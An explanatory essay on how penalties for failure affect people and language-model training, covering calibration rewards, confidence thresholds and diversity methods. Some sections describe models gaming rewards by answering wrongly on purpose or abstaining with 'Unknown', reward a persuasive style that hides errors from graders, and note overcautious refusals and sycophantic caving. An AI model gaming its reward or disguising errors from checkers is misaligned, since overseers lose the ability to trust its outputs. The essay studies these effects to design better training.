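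A small example shows how much the timing of penalties for failure matters. A worker's usual method succeeds 70% of the time. A new method either always succeeds (a 40% chance) or always fails (60%). The worker has two periods and can return to the usual method if the new one fails in the first. The table gives the worker's expected pay if each success that counts earns one point.

| What counts | Usual method throughout | New method first |
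|---|---|---|
| Successes in both periods | 1.40 | 1.22 |
| Successes in the second period only | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Second period only, but a failure in the first ends the job | 0.49 | 0.40 |

Trying the new method produces 0.3 fewer successes in the first period and 0.12 more in every later one, so a firm that will be around for at least three more periods should want the worker to try it. Under ordinary performance pay, the worker does better with the usual method. Forgiving a poor first period makes the new method the better choice, but the threat of dismissal makes the usual one better again. A severance payment of more than 0.3 points would restore the worker's incentive to try the new method.

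Ederer and Manso tested the theory in a laboratory experiment (*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, 2013). Participants ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing its location and the lemonade's price, colour, sugar content and lemon content. A letter from the previous manager recommended selling a sour, expensive, green lemonade in the business district. This worked reasonably well, but the best strategy was to sell a sweet, cheap, pink lemonade at the school. Moving to the school without also changing the recipe lowered profits, so participants could not find the best strategy by making small improvements to the old one.

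| Pay scheme | Participants | Finished at the school |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 51 | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 46 | 40% |
| Half of the profits from rounds 11 to 20 | 47 | 80% |
| The same, but low profits in rounds 1 to 10 end the game | 71 | 45% |
| The same, with compensation if the game ends early | 78 | 65% |

The threat of an early end removed most of the benefit of forgiving early losses, and compensation restored part of it. But ordinary profit sharing, which carried no such threat, produced the worst result. During the first ten rounds, people on that scheme left the business district only 51% of the time, compared with 82% for those whose early profits didn't count. Under profit sharing, more risk-averse people were also less likely to find the best strategy. In this experiment, the prospect of losing some income was enough to keep many people doing what they already knew.

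Tolerating failure alone wasn't the best policy either. People on the fixed wage lost no pay for failing, yet a quarter fewer of them ended up at the school than in the best group. They also took less care, with 55% keeping proper records of their choices and profits compared with 82% in the best group.

Because the experiment assigned people at random, it is better evidence of cause and effect than the surveys of managers or the analysts' careers, but it was a one-hour game in which participants earned an average of $24. Huang (2025), in *Replication of "Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?"*, registered a plan to repeat the experiment with at least 379 people in China and 144 in the United States. The registry still listed the study as ongoing in March 2026, and some caution is reasonable until there are results. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural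 sciences* (2026) reports attempts to repeat 274 positive findings published between 2009 and 2018, and 55.1% of the findings held up.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso looked for the same effect among working scientists. They compared biomedical researchers funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which backs people for years and tolerates early failure, with similarly accomplished researchers on ordinary government grants. The institute's researchers produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate. But the institute chooses whom to fund, so some of the difference may come from the researchers rather than the incentives, a problem Ederer and Manso raise about such studies in general.

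Strong incentives usually help in routine work. Ederer and Manso cite studies in which windscreen fitters, tree planters and typists all produced more when their pay depended more closely on output. These are rewards for results, not fines for mistakes, but they contradict the idea that people always work better when nothing is at stake. Much of what people ask chatbots is routine in this sense, since someone who wants a boiling point or a correct line of code doesn't need the chatbot to try something new.

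### Mistakes that nobody reports

Punishment can also change what an organisation knows about its own errors. For Edmondson's (1996) *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, medical investigators counted medication errors in eight hospital units. Amy Edmondson, who studies how organisations learn, expected the better-led units to have fewer errors, but they had more. She checked whether sicker patients explained this, but adjusting for how sick patients were made the link between better leadership and more errors slightly stronger.

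Her explanation is that the detected error rate depends on both how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them. For example, a unit that makes 10 errors and reports 80% of them shows 8, so it looks worse than a unit that makes 20 and reports a quarter of them, which shows 5. An observer who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results found that some units talked about mistakes much more openly than others. A nurse in a punitive unit told researchers, "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad", according to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001). Head nurses in more open units tended to wear scrubs instead of business suits and discussed their own mistakes with staff.

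The study covered only eight units and never established how many errors each one really made. Edmondson's larger follow-up, *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), covered 51 teams at a manufacturing company. Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that nobody will embarrass or punish a member for speaking up. Teams with more of it asked for more feedback, discussed errors more and experimented more, and this behaviour accounted for the link between psychological safety and better performance. The evidence is again correlational. Edmondson also notes that such behaviour takes time and may reduce efficiency in teams whose work is highly repetitive and needs little improvement.

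### Where the comparison holds

In the human studies, people become cautious when errors are visible and have serious consequences, the reward for boldness is uncertain, and a safe option is available. In the lemonade game, Ederer and Manso set the profit threshold low enough for people to reach it without leaving the business district, and they say the effect of the threat depends crucially on this safe option. If the school had been the only location profitable enough to reach the threshold, the same threat should have driven people to explore. The model that wrote hints about images became more assertive because it had no safe option.

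All three conditions hold when a program checks a model's answers and abstaining is penalised less than an error. They also hold in some safety training, where raters may see harm in a full answer but never in a refusal. Advice on disputed questions may be a third case, since part of the audience will dislike any clear view, though there is much less evidence for it.

The comparison with organisations that punish error doesn't hold for ordinary factual questions judged by people, because raters overlook many errors and mark down refusals and expressions of doubt. A closer match is a workplace where the boss can't check the facts and doesn't like to hear "I don't know". Employees there would learn to sound sure of themselves, and models trained on such ratings seem to learn the same.

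The comparison with the lemonade stand is less clear for creative writing. The two are similar in that a rater may dislike a story, and an ordinary plot is a safe option. But in Manso's model, the worker benefits from trying something new by learning from it and using the discovery later. A language model doesn't write a strange story during training in order to use what it learns later. Training adjusts its probabilities after each batch of answers, without any planning by the model.

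A problem similar to Manso's can still occur in training. If early penalties make a model stop producing unusual stories, the reward model never scores a good one, and training can't reinforce it. IBM's Granite model had this problem in reverse with "I don't know" on mathematics questions. So the case for tolerating early failure may apply to the training process even though it doesn't apply to the model as a worker.

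### Closer to firing than to fear

The analysts' careers suggest a better comparison than the frightened employee. Suppose half of a bank's analysts are bold, and each year 20% of the bold ones and 10% of the cautious ones lose their jobs. If the bank hires replacements in the same proportions as the remaining analysts, the ratio of bold to cautious analysts is multiplied by 0.8/0.9 each year. After ten years, only 24% of the analysts are bold, even though no analyst has become more cautious.

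Reinforcement learning selects among a model's answers in much the same way, and the model doesn't need to foresee a penalty or mind it. The resemblance isn't perfect, because a bank can dismiss one analyst without affecting the rest, whereas all of a model's answers come from the same parameters. Penalties on hard trivia questions could therefore stop a model from answering easy ones, which looks like fear spreading through a department but has a different cause.

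This difference affects how quickly behaviour responds to a rule. People can react to a threat before anyone carries it out, as participants in the lemonade game did when they read that low profits would end the game. Students in Chile could change their approach as soon as they knew the deduction was gone. But leading language models barely reacted when researchers announced a penalty in the prompt. Training does change their behaviour, but only after they have been penalised for mistakes, and the change persists after the penalty is removed.

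People can also overreact to a rare punishment. One public dismissal can silence an office for years, especially if nobody knows exactly what the offence was. In training, the effect of a penalty depends on how often it occurs as well as on its size. Standard training methods score each answer by itself, so a model's earlier failures don't count against it as an employee's might. Training can also average a model's results over eight attempts at the same question, but an inexperienced analyst can't offset one disastrous forecast that way.

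Hiding mistakes seems at first to be a purely human reaction, since a model in training can't decide to leave an error out of the records. But the penalty applies only to errors that the grader detects. Let d be the chance of detection, and suppose that an undetected error earns 1 point like a right answer. A wrong answer then earns an average of

$$(1-d)-\lambda d=1-(1+\lambda)d$$

If a more persuasive style lowers d, the chance that the grader catches an error, from 0.5 to 0.4, a wrong answer's average score rises by 0.2 points when the penalty λ is 1 and by a full point when λ is 9. Harsher penalties therefore increase the benefit of getting errors past the grader. At λ = 9 and d = 0.5, a model needs to be more than 80% sure of an answer for its expected score to be positive. If the model could reduce d to 0.1, a wrong answer would score zero on average, and the model could answer every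 question without expecting to lose points.

The counterpart of a hospital unit that stays silent about its errors is a model whose style makes its errors hard to spot. That style needn't be cautious. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers underestimate errors most in assertive texts, so a harsh penalty combined with weak checking could reward confidence. This is a prediction from the arithmetic, and the experiments that raised λ can't confirm it because they used questions with known answers, where style does little to hide errors.

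### Could criticism make a model anxious?

A stronger version of the workplace comparison is that a model which receives a lot of criticism in training develops an anxious or timid character. "Anxious" here describes behaviour, such as apologising without reason, asking for permission too often or abandoning a correct answer at the first objection, whether or not the model feels anything. This claim is speculation, and none of the experiments on penalties tested it directly.

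The comparison could still hold, because a language model has learned from a great deal of text by and about people, and certain habits go together in that text. People who face constant criticism, for example, may qualify every statement, apologise and defer to others. If training makes one of these habits more likely, it could make the others more likely too, because the model has learned to continue text as a consistent writer would. A penalty for wrong answers about chemistry might then make a model more apologetic when it discusses poetry.

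The model that Blank and colleagues studied apparently learned from a larger model, which wrote its preferred answers, to give in to objections. Nobody had punished it for disagreeing, so this suggests that a model can learn to be submissive from examples alone.

Evidence from the penalty experiments is mixed. Caution spread from hard trivia questions to easy ones, but these were the same kind of question. The caution that the *TruthRL* model learned on factual questions hardly carried over to mathematics, whereas a comparison model trained only to imitate "I don't know" answers abstained on most mathematics problems. If abstaining on unrelated questions is a sign of timidity, imitation produced far more timidity than punishment did. None of these studies measured apologies or requests for reassurance.

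One reason to doubt the comparison is that a model usually never reads the criticism. In reward-based training, a low score slightly changes the model's parameters, but the model receives no message such as "that was wrong". The nurse in the punitive unit remembered how her manager had treated her, while a numerical score gives a model no such memory. A model does read criticism when its training data contain dissatisfied users, or when it has to revise an answer after reading objections to it. If criticism can cause anxious behaviour at all, these conversations seem a more likely source than the size of λ.

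Anthropic considers the possibility worth addressing, and writes in its constitution for Claude that it hopes Claude can take responsibility for its mistakes without excessive anxiety or perfectionism. This is an aim for the model's character, not a finding about how penalties affect it.

To separate the explanations, researchers could train three copies of a model to abstain equally often on the same factual questions, one through numerical penalties, one by imitating examples and one with written criticism in the conversation. They would then compare how often each copy apologises, asks for reassurance or gives up a correct answer on unrelated tasks. The abstention rates must match, since otherwise a copy might seem more timid only because it had learned to answer less.

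## Can errors be discouraged without making answers bland?

A fixed penalty for wrong answers tends to reduce the number of right answers too, because the model avoids the penalty by giving less information. Researchers have tried to prevent this by scoring the model's stated confidence, penalising some errors more than others, and rewarding variety among good answers. These methods address different problems, so a model can state its confidence accurately and still write the same story every time, or write varied stories and still add needless warnings to medical advice.

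### Scoring the stated confidence

Che and colleagues scored stated confidence with the Brier score, the best-known proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is "proper" if a model does best on average by stating its true chance of being right. The Brier penalty is $(c-Y)^2$, where $c$ is the stated confidence and $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right. If it says 70%, its average penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. The average penalty rises to 0.27 if it says 95% and to 0.25 if it says 50%.

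Similar-looking rules can encourage overconfidence. If the penalty were just the distance between $c$ and $Y$, then for an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the expected penalty would be 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%. The model would minimize its expected penalty by claiming certainty about anything it is more likely to get right than wrong.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a paper accepted at the 2026 ICLR conference, subtract the Brier charge from the usual point for a right answer:

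$$R=Y-(c-Y)^2$$

They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons about the question, answers it, considers how the answer might be wrong and then states a confidence. If that confidence matches its actual chance $q$ of being right, it scores $q-q(1-q)=q^2$ on average. This is never below zero and rises with $q$, so a real attempt scores at least as well on average as giving up. A wrong answer loses 0.81 points at 90% confidence and 0.01 at 10%. Needless doubt also lowers the score, since a right answer gets 1 point at full confidence and 0.75 at 50%.

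The team trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions to make some hard or impossible to answer. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
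|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

*Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, an article from MIT's computer science department, reports a reduction of "up to 90 percent", which is presumably the fall from 0.37 to 0.03. On other subjects the calibration error only halved, to 0.21, which is still large. A model with that error might give 80% confidence to answers that are right 60% of the time. Ordinary RLVR left calibration on those subjects worse than before training.

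The method's main drawback is longer answers. RLCR answers averaged 249 word-pieces, compared with 92 for RLVR. When the researchers left out the written analysis of uncertainty, the average fell to 113 and the calibration error rose to 0.09, so most of the benefit remains with little added length.

The weight of the Brier penalty matters a great deal. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried doubling it in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. A model that honestly reports its probability $q$ of being right then gets an average reward of $q-2q(1-q)=q(2q-1)$, which is negative whenever $q$ is below 50%. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets a reward of 0, so the model does better on hard questions by answering wrongly on purpose. Che and colleagues' extra reward for right answers prevents this.

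That happened in some of their runs with Qwen2.5-3B. On the hardest HotpotQA questions, accuracy was 21% when they rewarded only correctness, 20% with the single penalty and 10% with the double penalty. On one set of mathematics problems, which the model normally got right 39% to 53% of the time depending on difficulty, the double penalty reduced accuracy to almost zero. On another set it barely changed accuracy, even on the hard problems. Models that had learned to exploit such rewards sometimes wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A harsh penalty can therefore make a model avoid answering even when training has no separate option to abstain.

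### Letting the user set the threshold

The person using a model usually knows best how serious a mistake would be. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) wanted a single model that answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold $t$ chosen by the user, which they call behavioural calibration. They first put $t$ in the prompt and deducted $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake, as Kalai and colleagues had proposed for tests. The model's abstention rate hardly changed with $t$, and it abstained too often even when mistakes carried no penalty.

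In their second design, the model states a confidence $c$ and a simple rule withholds the answer if $c$ is below $t$. To train it, they considered every threshold from 0 to 1. At each one, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention $2t-1$, which works out at a penalty weight of $\lambda=t/(1-t)$. Averaged over all thresholds, the reward is

$$2cY-c^2=Y-(c-Y)^2$$

This is exactly the RLCR reward. Training on it amounts to training at every penalty weight at once, so the user can choose the weight after training.

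On 100 very hard mathematics problems, a small Qwen3 model trained this way got 39.5% right, compared with 36.1% after ordinary reinforcement learning. It gave a right answer more confidence than a wrong one 90% of the time, up from 79%. GPT-5 got 68% of the problems right but gave a right answer more confidence than a wrong one only 71% of the time. Evidently, a model can be much better at mathematics even though its confidence is a less reliable sign of whether an answer is right.

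Some of this skill carried over to factual questions, although the training had used only mathematics. The small model could correctly answer only 6% of the questions. With the threshold at 50%, it either answered correctly or rightly abstained on 54% of them, up from 14% before training. It gave overconfident wrong answers to almost all of the remaining 46%.

Wu and colleagues also trained models to attach a confidence to each step of a solution, so that an interface can show the whole answer and highlight the doubtful steps. Training checked only the final result, so they had to combine the step confidences into one number. Using the lowest confidence worked better than multiplying them. Ten steps at 80% each multiply to 11%, which may be about right for a wrong solution even though 80% is far too high for its faulty steps. Using the lowest confidence forces the model to give the weakest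 step a low score. With that rule, right steps received higher confidence than wrong ones 79% of the time, up from 62%. This version seems the most promising against blandness in long factual answers, because the model can flag a doubtful claim instead of leaving it out.

Putting the threshold in the prompt can work if the training is changed. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trace the earlier failure to two features of the training. First, dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels λ whenever a group contains only two different rewards. Second, $t/(1-t)$ becomes enormous as $t$ approaches 1, so a few strict prompts can dominate the training. They dropped the division and multiplied every reward by $(1-t)^b$, with $b$ rising from 0 to 1 during training. At $b=1$, a right answer earns $1-t$ and a wrong one loses $t$,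 so neither amount can exceed 1, and λ stays the same.

As the stated target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions their 4-billion-parameter model abstained on rose from about 19% to about 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from 68% to 81%, still well short of the strictest target of 90%. On competition mathematics, though, raising a low target removed many wrong answers and hardly any right ones. Mohamadi and colleagues had found that a single model trained at varying penalties mostly learned one level of caution. This newer result suggests that the training method was at least part of the reason.

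All these experiments used questions with checkable answers. A story is not correct or incorrect, so a model has no probability of correctness to report. Accurate confidence also would not remove a stock line such as "consult a professional", which does not express doubt about the answer.

### Heavier penalties for errors that are becoming habits

Standard RLVR gives every wrong answer to a question the same penalty. In *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction*, Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026) make it depend on how much more likely the model has become to give that answer since training began:

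$$\delta=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},\qquad A'=A\,\big(1+\alpha\log(1+e^{\delta})\big)$$

$A$ is the usual negative advantage of a wrong answer, and α sets the strength of the correction. Right answers keep their usual reward. At α = 1, a mistake that has become much more common ($\delta=2$) gets 3.1 times the usual penalty, one whose probability hasn't changed gets 1.7 times, and one that has become much rarer ($\delta=-3$) gets 1.05 times.

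The table shows accuracy (Pass@1) and success within 32 attempts (Pass@32) on 500 competition problems.

| Model | Training | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | None | 63.0% | 93.5% |
| | Standard | 73.4% | 91.3% |
| | Weighted penalty | 74.2% | 94.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | None | 60.2% | 90.6% |
| | Standard | 69.4% | 88.6% |
| | Weighted penalty | 70.1% | 91.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 48.1% | 84.8% |
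| | Standard | 52.9% | 79.3% |
| | Weighted penalty | 54.1% | 81.5% |

The weighted penalty kept the gain in accuracy. It also reversed the loss at 32 attempts in the two Qwen models, but Llama recovered only 2.2 of the 5.5 points it had lost.

It's less clear that the gains come from targeting confident errors. In practice, Xu and colleagues divide δ by the number of word-pieces in the answer, which probably leaves it close to zero for most mistakes, so most would get about 1.7 times the usual penalty regardless of how common they had become. Tang and colleagues got their best results by doubling the penalty for every error, so a general increase might explain some of the improvement. But a variant that adds no extra penalty unless δ is above zero still reached 93.1% at 32 attempts on the first model. Training with a uniform penalty of 1.7 times the usual would show whether the targeting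 helps.

Either way, larger penalties were associated with more varied correct answers. The models had no option to abstain, so the experiment doesn't show whether such a penalty would make a model hedge.

### Rewarding variety only among right answers

An obvious way to keep a model varied is to give it a bonus for unlikely answers, but this also rewards unusual mistakes. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, therefore treat right and wrong answers differently:

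$$A'=\begin{cases}A-\gamma_p\log\pi(y\mid x) & \text{if right}\\ A+\gamma_n\log\pi(y\mid x) & \text{if wrong}\end{cases}$$

The logarithm of a probability is negative, so every right answer gets a bonus, which is larger for less probable answers. With $\gamma_p=0.03$, a right answer with a log-probability of −20 gains 0.6 and one at −50 gains 1.5.

In mathematics, differential smoothing raised Pass@1 by 0.2% to 2.9% over standard training and Pass@64 by 0.5% to 6.7%, depending on the model and test. In one comparison with the untrained model, standard training raised accuracy by 9.5 points with one attempt but lowered it by 3.8 points with 8,192 attempts. Differential smoothing raised it by 12.7 points with one attempt and 1.6 points with 8,192.

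The second line of the formula penalises rare mistakes the most. This doesn't quite contradict Xu and colleagues' approach, despite appearing to be its opposite, because a rare mistake can still have become more common since training began. But penalising unlikely options risks the squeezing effect. Gai and colleagues accept this risk for wrong answers, where variety has no value, and rely on the bonus to spread probability among the right ones. Using the penalty and the bonus together worked better than using either alone.

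They also found that a plain bonus for variety, applied to all answers, worked better on problems with more correct solutions. It lowered the success rate over eight attempts by 9% on logic puzzles with an average of 1.5 correct solutions and by 6% on mathematics problems with 3.7, but raised it by 3.4% on number puzzles with 15.7. A request for a story has a vast number of good answers, so the bonus might work well there, but this study tested only mathematics and puzzles.

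### When nobody knows which answer is best

Hahami and colleagues' proposal for uncertain rewards was to mark risky answers down, which favours the conventional story. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, treat the same uncertainty as a reason to give several different answers. They replace the single reward with a distribution of possible rewards, such as one for each kind of reader. The model writes $n$ answers, and for each possible reward only the best of them counts:

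$$\mathbb{E}_{R}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,\dots,y_n}\Big[\max_i R(y_i)\Big]$$

Suppose 80% of readers want a comic story and 20% a sad one, and the model writes two. If each story is comic with probability $p$, the chance that at least one suits a randomly chosen reader is

$$0.8\big(1-(1-p)^2\big)+0.2\,(1-p^2)$$

This is highest at $p=0.8$, so the model should write comic stories 80% of the time. Ordinary preference training with a weak KL anchor would make nearly all of them comic. Writing three stories instead of two lowers the best $p$ to 0.67.

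One of the experiments compares this directly with pessimism. A small Gemma model learned mathematics from eight judges. Only six, three or one of them had the right answer, depending on the setup, and the training didn't reveal which. The new method handled the bad judges better than ordinary training did, and better than two cautious alternatives, one that used the lowest of the eight scores and one that subtracted their standard deviation from the average. In this experiment, then, marking down uncertain answers wasn't the best defence against an unreliable reward.

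In another experiment, each of four rewards required a correct answer in a different length range. Ordinary training produced answers mostly between 400 and 1,600 characters long, while the new method covered all four ranges with the same overall accuracy. Length is easy to specify in advance, but for fiction someone would first have to work out readers' tastes and how common each one is. The paper has no experiment on stories.

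### Preference training for more varied stories

Several methods target creative writing. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) keeps the ordinary DPO loss, but the chosen answer is a good one that is rare among the model's samples, and the rejected answer is a poor one that is common. In story writing with Llama 3.1 8B, one setting made the output 74.6% more diverse than ordinary DPO did, while measured quality fell by 6.4%. The method still penalises rejected answers, but because the model often gives those answers, the penalty should help spread probability instead of concentrating it.

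Other methods reward a whole group of answers. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) introduces Diversity Quality Optimization (DQO), which turns each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measures the volume that these lists span. For two answers with similarity $s$, a simple version of the measure is the determinant

$$\begin{vmatrix}1 & s\\ s & 1\end{vmatrix}=1-s^2$$

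It is 0 for identical answers, 0.19 at a similarity of 0.9 and 0.75 at 0.5. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), from Meta and two universities, instead uses a trained classifier to judge which answers really differ. On five tests of instruction following and creative writing, its models scored higher on quality and novelty than models trained for quality alone.

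GX-Chen and colleagues object that multiplying quality by diversity can rank a varied set of worse answers above a less varied set of better ones. In a comparison of diversity methods in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), an earlier method called Diversified DPO scored only 0.534 out of 1 for quality, and fewer than 2% of its stories were complete. DQO scored 0.983 for quality and covered more genres than the original model, but its stories varied less in tone and character names. The paper's own method scored slightly higher than DQO on quality and covered about 50% more genres, tones and styles. Its developers ran the rival methods on their own data, so other researchers might get different rankings.

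Supervised fine-tuning can also restore variety. *CreativeInstruct* (2026) describes training a model on texts that a base model and its post-trained version wrote together, taking turns within each text. The resulting model's stories had more varied structures, with little loss of quality, and human raters preferred them for creativity. Those ratings are important because most of these methods are tested only for diversity, not originality.

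Training directly on creative answers reinforces particular responses. Albalak and colleagues call this the creative paradox and avoid it with their guiding texts. Verbalized sampling, which involves prompting a model for several answers with their probabilities, requires no training.

### Use in commercial models

OpenAI's safe-completion training for GPT-5, which penalizes more severe content more heavily, is the clearest case of a more selective penalty in a commercial model. The evidence for the other methods comes mainly from experiments on open models, most with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

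Commercial models differ in how well their stated confidence predicts their accuracy. Wu and colleagues asked leading models of the time to state their confidence on hard mathematics problems. Accuracy rose clearly with confidence for OpenAI's GPT-5 and o4-mini, but hardly changed for the others, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI may have trained its models to report confidence, but something else in their training could also have produced this pattern.
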